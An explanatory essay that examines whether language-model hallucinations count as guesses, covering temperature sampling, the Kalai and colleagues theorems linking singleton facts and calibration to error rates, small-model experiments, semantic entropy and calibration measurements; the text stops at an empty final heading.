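# Are hallucinated answers from language models guesses?

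## What would make a wrong answer a guess?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer a factual question with a specific, plausible and false statement presented as fact. Researchers call this a hallucination. A common explanation is that the model is guessing, meaning that it lacks the answer but gives one anyway. Researchers at OpenAI made this explanation prominent by comparing models to students who write something down for a hard exam question rather than leave it blank.

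The leading example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is a small test of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew, in the format DD-MM. It gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01 on three separate attempts. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three dates are wrong.

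When people say that someone guessed, they mean several things at once. Some of these may not be true of a program that printed "15-06", even though it is natural to say that it guessed. How we should interpret the three dates depends on how a model comes to give different answers to the same question.

### How one question yields three dates

A language model produces text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as Stanford University's lecture slides *Introduction to Large Language Models* explain. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text as input.

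The picking can go two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws a token at random, so that a token with a probability of 10% comes up in about one draw in ten. A setting called temperature, written T, shapes the draw. University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, also lecture slides, gives the formula, in which s(w) is the score of token w and the sum runs over all tokens w′:

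P(w) = e^(s(w)/T) / Σ e^(s(w′)/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures increase the ratios between them. A token twice as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes four times as likely at 0.5 and about ten times as likely at 0.3. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token instead.

Some invented numbers show what this does to a birthday. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the day is one token and the month another, and that the model gives the days these probabilities:

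| Day | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 12% | 51% | 100% |
| 15 | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| 03 | 8% | 13% | 0% |
| the other 28 days together | 70% | 8% | 0% |

At temperature 1, three runs would begin with three different days 86% of the time. At 0.3 this falls to about 24%, and at 0 it never happens.

The model then generates the month in the same way, with probabilities that depend on the day already in the text. If "01" is the most likely month after the day "01", at 30%, the full date 01-01 has a probability of 0.12 × 0.30, or 3.6%, at temperature 1. If "06" has a probability of 15% after the day "15", the date 15-06 has a probability of 1.5%. The model's answer distribution for a question is the set of probabilities for every answer it could give. Paraphrases such as "3 July" and "the third of July" count as one answer.

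Greedy decoding hides all this. With the numbers above it would print 01-01 on every run, although the model gives more than 96% of its probability to other dates. Someone who asked ten times would get the same date ten times and might well take the repetition for knowledge. A famous birthday to which the model gave 99% would look exactly the same from outside. (The repetition is not quite guaranteed in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can return varying text even at temperature 0.)

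The temperature setting therefore matters for the birthday test. DeepSeek reports using a temperature of 0.3 in its web and app versions of a March 2025 release of V3, and Kalai and his co-authors used the app that May. They do not report the temperature, but it seems likely that this setting applied. If it did, getting three different dates in three attempts is fairly good evidence that no single date was far more probable than the rest, because a clear favourite would have come up at least twice, though three attempts are a small sample.

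### When a wide spread means missing knowledge

A model can know the answer perfectly well and still produce several different valid responses, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes, so a spread-out answer distribution need not mean that the model lacks knowledge. Asked to name a city in France, a model may divide its probability among Paris, Lyon and Marseille, all of which are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses the standard terms epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, as when several responses are equally valid or a phrase is ambiguous, so more data would not remove it. Only epistemic uncertainty has much to do with guessing at a fact.

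Some cases fall awkwardly in between. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models (models released for anyone to run) asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these questions and answered the rest. The researchers reasonably call such answers guesses, but the model has to guess which chief the asker had in mind, and knowing the tribe of every chief in history wouldn't help. We can't tell from this study whether the models' probability was spread over several tribes, because the researchers ran every model at temperature 0 and the service they used returned no token probabilities. They had only the wording of the answers to go on.

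Even when the spread does come from missing knowledge, it gives the chance of error only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. A model can be calibrated and still know very little. For example, a model that gave every day of the year a probability of 1 in 365 when asked for people's birthdays would be calibrated but almost always wrong.

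How much we can rely on a model's calibration depends on its stage of training. A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The version of DeepSeek-V3 in the app has been through post-training. So even if someone had found that the model gave 15-06 a probability of 1.5%, we couldn't conclude that answers at 1.5% are right 1.5% of the time.

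The word "confident" adds to the confusion because many definitions of hallucination include it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, describes hallucinations as plausible but false statements and also as cases where a model "confidently" generates an untrue answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

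Kim and colleagues want to reserve the term "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no uncertainty. This is a sensible rule for sorting replies, but it depends only on their wording. By that rule, the date 15-06 is a confident answer because the model printed it without a "perhaps", even if its probability was 1.5%. The same date can therefore be both a confident hallucination and a guess, as when a student bluffs by writing down an exact date picked more or less at random.

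### Three criteria

Suppose a history exam asks for the year of a treaty, and a student remembers only the decade. She knows she has no good reason to pick one year over another, but she writes 1746 because a blank answer gets no marks. If the examiner had announced that students would lose three marks for every wrong answer, she would have left it blank.

Anyone would call her answer a guess. There are, however, three separate facts about her that could justify the word, and each gives a different criterion:

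- The spread criterion: an answer is a guess if the answerer's probability is spread over rival answers. The student's is spread over ten years.
- The awareness criterion: an answer is a guess if the answerer registers its own uncertainty and answers anyway.
- The stakes criterion: an answer is a guess if the choice between answering and abstaining (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know") depends on what an error costs.

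Because several years seem possible to the student, she notices that she is unsure, and because she notices, she can weigh leaving a blank against giving a wrong answer. The exam analogy draws on all three of these features. Kalai and colleagues (2025) write that students hand in answers in which they have little confidence, which concerns their awareness of being unsure. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that students adjust their guessing to a known grading system and that people guess more in exams than in everyday life, which shows that the stakes matter too.

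A language model could meet the spread criterion without anything in it that amounts to noticing its uncertainty. It computes probabilities for every token it writes, but the procedure that picks the token doesn't need to check whether the distribution was narrow or wide. If the procedure picks "15", the text that goes back into the model for the next step contains "15" and no record of whether its probability was 10% or 99%. Models might also have an internal signal that tracks their uncertainty, but whether they do is an empirical question that the generation procedure doesn't settle.

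A model could also meet the awareness criterion but fail the stakes criterion. It might carry a usable signal of its own uncertainty and yet answer just as often when an error loses nine points as when it loses none, like a student who knows she doesn't know the answer but writes something down whatever the marking scheme. The argument that scoring rewards guessing has to distinguish a reward during training from a penalty on the present question. Training that rewards answers and never abstentions could produce a model that answers everything, out of something closer to habit than calculation. The incentive would explain why the model answers, but the model could still fail the stakes criterion.

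A wrong answer can also fail the spread criterion. If a model gives 95% of its probability to one false date, it will produce that date nearly every time. "Guess" seems the wrong word for that answer, just as it would if a student had firmly misremembered the year. The more often this happens in models, the smaller the share of hallucinations that can be described as guesses.

By these criteria, the birthday test only partly supports the analogy. The three dates are evidence of a spread, but they don't settle whether the model was aware of its ignorance. The prompt asked it to answer only if it knew, and it answered all three times. It may have registered its ignorance and answered anyway, it may have registered nothing, or the request for a date in a fixed format may have outweighed the condition. The test has no bearing on stakes, because the prompt set no penalty for an error.

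The example that replaces it in the *Nature* version is weaker still. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong expansions, among them "Perfect Guard Group Buy". With only one answer from each model, the disagreement between them doesn't show a spread within any of them, because each might give its own expansion with high probability. An acronym can also have several correct readings, and ChatGPT's reply began by mentioning that this one could stand for different things. Kalai and colleagues describe all three replies as guesses. They may be guesses by the spread criterion, but finding out would require asking each model more than once.

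There are other descriptions of made-up answers, and some could be true even if the answers are also guesses in some sense. On the extrapolation view, a model extends patterns in its training text to cases the text did not cover, and a false date comes from following such a pattern. Confabulation is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in knowledge without intent to deceive, as Kim and colleagues explain, and patients typically give these accounts with high confidence. On the bullshit view, models "are not designed to represent the world at all", a line quoted in Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, so the truth of an answer plays no part in how it is produced. On the role-play view, the model continues the part of a character, usually a well-informed assistant, and the false date is something that character might plausibly say.

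## Why does training leave a model to fill in facts it never learned?

No rule connects Adam Kalai's name to his birthday, so a model can't work out the date if it wasn't in its training text. But a model that has learned to add can get a sum right without having seen it before. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like birthdays arbitrary and facts like sums systematic. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the publication date of *The Shining* is also arbitrary, since no underlying rule dictates that it must be 1977.

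A model that never learned the date writes one anyway partly because its training text contains false statements. But Kalai, Vempala and their co-authors argue that models would make things up even if every training sentence were true, because pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, rewards a model for predicting text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts the text well, but if the same program writes its own sentences, it will describe lunches that nobody ate. To predict what people write about their lunches, a model has to give some probability to lunches it has never read about, and most of those never happened.

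### Using the model as a classifier

A model can avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating true sentences from its training text. Both kinds of model are bad at predicting new text, so a proof that language models err has to use the fact that they predict text well. Kalai and colleagues do this by treating the language model as a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories.

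They imagine a test made up of plausible statements. Half of the statements come from genuine text and are all true, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random. The task is to sort the valid statements from the errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a fixed threshold, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem then relates how often the model writes falsehoods to how badly it does on the test:

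err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, meaning the probability that a statement it generates is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model puts in the wrong category ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors, so |V|/|E| is small when every truth has many false alternatives.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the share of genuine text that those statements make up.

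An example with invented numbers illustrates the inequality. Suppose that people write about ten birthdays equally often, and that a model has learned eight of them but has never seen the other two. There are ten true statements and 3,640 false ones, so the threshold is 1/3,640. The model gives each of the eight known birthdays a probability of 10%. For each of the other two people, it spreads 10% evenly over 365 days, which leaves every date just below the threshold. It therefore rejects the two true dates along with all the false ones. Those two dates are a fifth of the true statements, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is 10%. With |V|/|E| at 0.3% and δ at 0, the error rate must be at least 19.7% by the theorem. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model writes about the two people 20% of the time and gives the right day only once in 365 attempts on average.

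The proof deals separately with the two ways of misclassifying a statement. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. For true statements that the model rejects, the proof uses calibration. In the example, the rejected birthdays make up 20% of genuine text, so a model with δ = 0 must also put 20% of its own probability on statements below the threshold. There are few true statements and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that 20% must go to falsehoods.

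Without calibration the argument fails, as two other ways of handling the unlearned birthdays show:

| What the model does about the two people | False statements | δ | Minimum error from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| spreads its probability over all 365 dates | 19.9% | 0% | 19.7% |
| never writes about them | 0% | 20% | none |
| always gives each of them one particular wrong date | 20% | 20% | none |

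A model that never writes about the two people avoids all errors, but it puts 100% of its probability on statements that make up only 80% of genuine text. A model that settles on one wrong date for each person is just as miscalibrated and still makes errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a more general version of this point using the framework from Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper. They assume that truths are rare among possible statements, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. A model that gives any probability to unseen statements will then almost certainly give some to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Most of that probability lands on falsehoods if the model spreads it widely, because falsehoods far outnumber truths, and if the model puts it all on one statement, that statement is almost certainly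 false.

The model that spreads its probability over 365 dates meets the spread criterion for guessing, but the model with one fixed wrong date does not, even though both write falsehoods equally often. A δ of 0 does not completely rule out firm errors, because δ compares only totals. A model can give one false date a high probability and make up for it elsewhere.

Pretraining should push δ towards zero. It adjusts the model to lower its loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over genuine texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of genuine text and the model gives them 90% of its probability. Scaling their probabilities down a little and all the others up would then lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss under this kind of rescaling, so δ is zero once no such rescaling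 lowers the loss. A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration, which a model can achieve without knowing any facts.

### Estimating the unseen from facts seen once

The inequality is of little use unless we know how badly a model would do on the test. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the training data alone. In their simplified setting, every question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possibilities, independently of the other questions. Each training example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question whose answer appears in exactly one of the N training examples, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N.

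The trouble comes from facts that don't appear in the training data at all. Facts that appear once, called singletons, are counted only to estimate how much is missing, and a model could have memorized all of them perfectly. The estimate uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species in her collection. The method estimates a 20/100 chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species, because if she set aside one of the 100 at random, there would be a 20/100 chance that its species was absent from the other 99. In the same way, if 20% of training examples are singletons, the model will never have seen the answer to about 20% of future questions that have one.

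The theorem on arbitrary facts builds on this estimate. With a probability of at least 99% over the draw of facts and training examples, any method of training produces a model for which:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). For birthdays |E_c| is 364, so 2/|E_c| is about 0.5%. Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. Some calibrated model, with δ = 0, has an error rate no higher than sr − sr/365 + 13/√N. If the singleton rate is 20%, the two limits come out as follows:

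| Birthday examples in training (N) | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | Error rate that some calibrated model need not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The minimum is lower for a million examples because the proof has to allow for more luck in a smaller sample. The lower minimum doesn't imply that a model with less training data makes fewer errors. In a small sample, the share of singletons may be a poor estimate of the share of unseen facts, and a model may happen to do well on answers it hasn't seen. The √N term is a generous allowance for both. Below about 330,000 examples, it cancels the whole 20%, and the theorem then implies nothing about the error rate.

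Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a fair approximation for very large N, but the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts, and the error rate weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text. If 80 of 100 examples gave Einstein's birthday and the other 20 gave the birthdays of 20 different people, the singleton rate would be 20%, although 20 of the 21 facts appeared only once. A model trained on those examples would correctly answer the questions about Einstein, which would make up 80% of the total.

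The 20% is also hypothetical, and the rate in a real training corpus is an open question. Kalai and Vempala give good reasons, though not a measurement, for expecting a substantial share of facts to appear only once, even in something the size of the web. They argue that public meeting notes and many online posts contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats, that developers deliberately remove duplicates from training data, and that in many kinds of data the share of items seen once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

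### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in their training sets. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the item before it. The facts were six-item lists from the film database IMDb, giving actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and then generated 10,000 more, and any generated list that wasn't in the set of true ones counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

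A hallucination rate of 50% when every fact is a singleton need not violate the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration rose along with that rate. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality strictly and treat it as a guide to the direction of the effect. They found that the strength of the relationship varied a good deal with the model and the data.

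A bigram model can also make mistakes about films it has seen. Once it has written a director's name, it can no longer use the film's title, so it may give the genre and year of another film by the same director. Some of the hallucinations in this experiment probably come from the model's short memory rather than missing facts, and Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory hallucinate less.

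They then took four small, older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, and trained them further on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to less hallucination. The researchers also deliberately made calibration worse by repeating some of the biographies. In the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%.

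The theorem allows this reduction, since a less calibrated model can err less. But Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the model wrote without being asked a question. When they asked it to complete sentences about particular people, its error rate was roughly the same as before the repetition. So the model seems to have been writing more often about facts it had already learned, rather than learning more of them, much like the imaginary model that never mentions the two people with unknown birthdays. A model that has to answer a user's question can't choose which facts to write about.

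The results also depended on the kind of model. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in basic design to current chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely corroborating their account. It supports the claim that facts that appear only once in training lead to made-up statements, at least in small models trained on tidy synthetic data. It isn't a fully independent check, since the initials and affiliations of its two listed reviewers match those of Kalai and Vempala. It also doesn't estimate how much of a large model's hallucination comes from such facts.

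### Letter counting and invented references

Some errors don't involve rare facts. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, and the question contains all the information needed to find it.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, meaning models that represent the problem badly. A language model receives DEEPSEEK as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference in their answers comes from how they handle the problem.

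Older language models that predicted each word from only the previous two give a cleaner example. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its only input in both cases is "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong half the time, however much text it was trained on.

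DeepSeek-V3's changing letter counts suggest that its probability was spread over at least two answers, which would meet the spread criterion for a guess. But it would be misleading to say the model guessed because it lacked a fact, when what it lacked was a workable way of counting. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text is a different case, because it has learned something false.

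Invented references are a more awkward case for the singleton account because they seem to be exactly the kind of arbitrary fact that the theorem covers. They are among the best-known hallucinations, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented legal cases. Kalai and colleagues open their preprint with another example, in which they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and each made up a different one. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", a believable title for a thesis in his field. The real title is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*.

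However, publications should rarely be singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data. Authors want people to notice their work, so a title tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala concluded from this that inventing references is not statistically necessary, but models still invented them. The *Nature* version acknowledges this problem and suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

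Kalai and colleagues are right that invented references don't contradict the theorem, but because it sets only a minimum and allows any number of further errors, it can't explain them either. Their suggestion about unreliable storage is plausible, but they don't test it. If it is correct, many of the facts that a model "never learned" appeared several times in its training text, and counting singletons will underestimate how often a model has to answer without the fact it needs.

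### Why abstaining changes the result

Both theorems tie errors to calibration, and a model can give up calibration by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only in base models. Their example of a system that never hallucinates has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or compute. This system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text. That isn't a flaw, since δ here measures how closely a model's output matches its training text, and a system can depart from that text by saying more often that it doesn't know. Post-training can also move a model toward abstaining, because the aim is no longer just to match text.

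Adding many "I don't know" answers to the pretraining data would not remove these errors, because the theorem on arbitrary facts already allows for such answers. To prove the theorem's upper limit, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data and picks at random when it has no answer. For each question, the model outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that reply appears in genuine text. If people reply "I don't know" to 30% of the questions about a certain birthday, the model also abstains 30% of the time, whether or not it has learned the date. Its abstentions reflect what the people who wrote the text didn't know, which has no particular connection with the gaps in its own knowledge.

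The same proof makes precise what it means for a model to lack a fact. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, nothing the model does can depend on it, so we can treat the birthday as if it were picked at random after training. A model that names a date for that person is answering without the information it needs, which is a large part of what people mean by guessing.

The proof depends only on the probabilities that training produces, so it holds whether or not the model registers that it lacks the information. A base model that could pick out every birthday it had never learned would have the same minimum error rate as one that couldn't tell those birthdays from the rest. Kalai and Vempala knew of evidence that models can detect some of their own hallucinations, and they saw no conflict with their result. They remark that even an ideal superintelligent model should hallucinate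 if its goal is predictive accuracy.

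## Are made-up answers the ones the model gives low probability?

The calibrated model in Kalai and colleagues' proof picks at random among the dates it cannot tell apart. By the spread criterion, any date it gives for a birthday it never learned is a guess. Real models may behave differently, and researchers can check by comparing a model's probabilities when it answers wrongly with its probabilities when it answers correctly. The probability of the sentence the model wrote is a poor measure of spread, though it is the obvious one to look up.

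### Why not use the probability of the sentence?

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls as the sentence gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and a twenty-token answer 12%, even if both give the same date.

Paraphrases cause a separate problem, because they split an answer's probability among several wordings. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives 50% to "Paris", 20% to "It's Paris", 15% to "The capital of France is Paris" and 14% to other wordings of the same answer. No single wording has a probability above 50%, but together they give Paris 99%.

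A common way to correct for length is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) that this has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. The average can hide how improbable a key detail is. For example, suppose a model states a birthday in an eight-token sentence ending in "15 June", in which the day has a probability of 10%, the month 15% and each of the other six tokens 99%. The date has a probability of 1.5%, but the average corresponds to 59% per token, because the six likely tokens outnumber the two that give the date.

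### Measuring the spread over meanings

Farquhar and colleagues instead measure semantic entropy, which is low when a model's answers all mean the same thing and high when they spread over many meanings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The researchers drew ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other, given the question. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judge this.
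3. Estimate the probability p of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups.

The token probabilities of the sampled answers can supply an estimate of p. Where a company doesn't reveal them, p can simply be the share of samples that fall in the group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well. Suppose ten samples name four different birthdays:

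| Date | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 3 July | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1 January | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 9 May | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.28 |

The semantic entropy is 1.28 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If all ten samples gave the same date, they would form one group with p = 1, and the entropy would be 0 because ln 1 = 0.

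Ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. The estimate can't exceed 2.30, the value for ten different dates, even though a model that spread its probability evenly over 365 days would have a true entropy of 5.90. The estimate can also be 0 when the model gives some probability to other dates. A model that gives one date 90% of its probability will produce that date in all ten samples about 35% of the time.

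The grouping step also requires judgement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain, although every answer was consistent with the reference answer, 1998.

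Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a biography twice may mention different facts or put them in a different order. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split them into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and measured how much those answers and the original claim varied. On these biographies, the method picked out false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

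Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. They call these errors confabulations, a use of the word slightly different from its clinical sense. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. By the spread criterion, both answers are guesses, even though one is correct.

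The researchers exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text and systematic failures of reasoning. Sampling can't expose these errors because the samples all agree. Low semantic entropy therefore means that the model keeps giving the same answer, which may be false.

### Do the probabilities match accuracy?

A model's probabilities give its chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. Researchers usually check this with a calibration plot. They sort the model's answers to many questions into bins by the probability the model gave each answer, and plot the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

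Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the plot to one number, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that were right, and conf_b is their average probability. With invented results for 100 answers, the calculation looks like this:

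| Answers in bin | Average probability | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 30 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 0 points |

The ECE is 9 percentage points, usually written 0.09.

Much of the early work used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, so length and paraphrasing don't affect its probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on such questions when they were in the right format. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They used the probability it gave to "True", which they call P(True), as its confidence. OpenAI also used multiple-choice questions in 2023 when it found that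 GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) shows how badly calibrated an older model could be. On practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. When GPT-3.5 gave similar probabilities, it was right only 55% of the time. Nearly half of the answers in GPT-3.5's most confident group were therefore wrong, and these errors fail the spread criterion because the model had left very little probability for the other options.

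### Calibration on open questions

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple extended the test to questions with free-form answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They graded the largest group's answer as right or wrong and used that group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, for example, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%.

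They ran more than 650 such experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two of their four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions. OpenAI selected the SimpleQA questions because they were hard for its models. The other two datasets contain mathematics problems, at school level in GSM8K and mostly at competition level in OpenMathInstruct-2. Each prompt began with five worked examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer.

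Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Model size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. So when samples from one of these base models give several different dates, the share giving the most common date is a fair estimate of the chance that date is right, at least for questions like those in the test.

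Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that applies Kalai and colleagues' argument about rescaling to a model's most probable answers. Suppose a base model gave those answers 70% probability on a group of questions but was right on only 60% of them. Lowering the 70% would be a simple improvement, so pretraining should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They conjecture, but don't fully prove, that pretraining removes all such improvements.

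The conjecture requires a model to be able to compute the distribution of its answers before writing any of them, so that it can lower the probability of its most likely answer from the first token onwards. It doesn't need the correct answer to do this. The researchers tested the condition on GSM8K by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. The models were well calibrated where the add-ons succeeded. The add-ons did worst where the model normally reasoned in writing, and calibration was also poor there.

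### What post-training and written reasoning change

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated in the same experiments, usually because they were overconfident. To find out which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned to imitate example responses, and one that was also trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The last version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

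This fits the theory, because imitating examples uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, while preference optimization uses a different kind. It also suggests that turning a base model into an assistant doesn't have to ruin its calibration, but comparing models from one family of small models can't establish that for assistants in general.

Writing out their reasoning made even base models less well calibrated. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right but often appeared in well under 100% of the samples, so the models were underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned in writing were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems. Getting different final answers across 50 worked solutions therefore doesn't show that a model can't solve the problem. The researchers didn't test written reasoning on factual questions, so its effect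 on made-up dates or names remains open.

For Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2, a smoothed version of ECE ranged from about 0.02 to about 0.95 across the six combinations of model version and answer style. An error of 0.95 means confidence and accuracy are almost as far apart as possible.

Overconfidence can hide a model's lack of knowledge. Lowering the temperature concentrates the model's probability on its most likely date without adding any information about the birthday. If post-training has a similar effect, the model will repeat one wrong date more often and its answer will look less like a guess. A chatbot can therefore lack a fact completely and still fail the spread criterion, which makes the criterion harder to apply to chatbots than to base models.

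### How many errors does the spread reveal?

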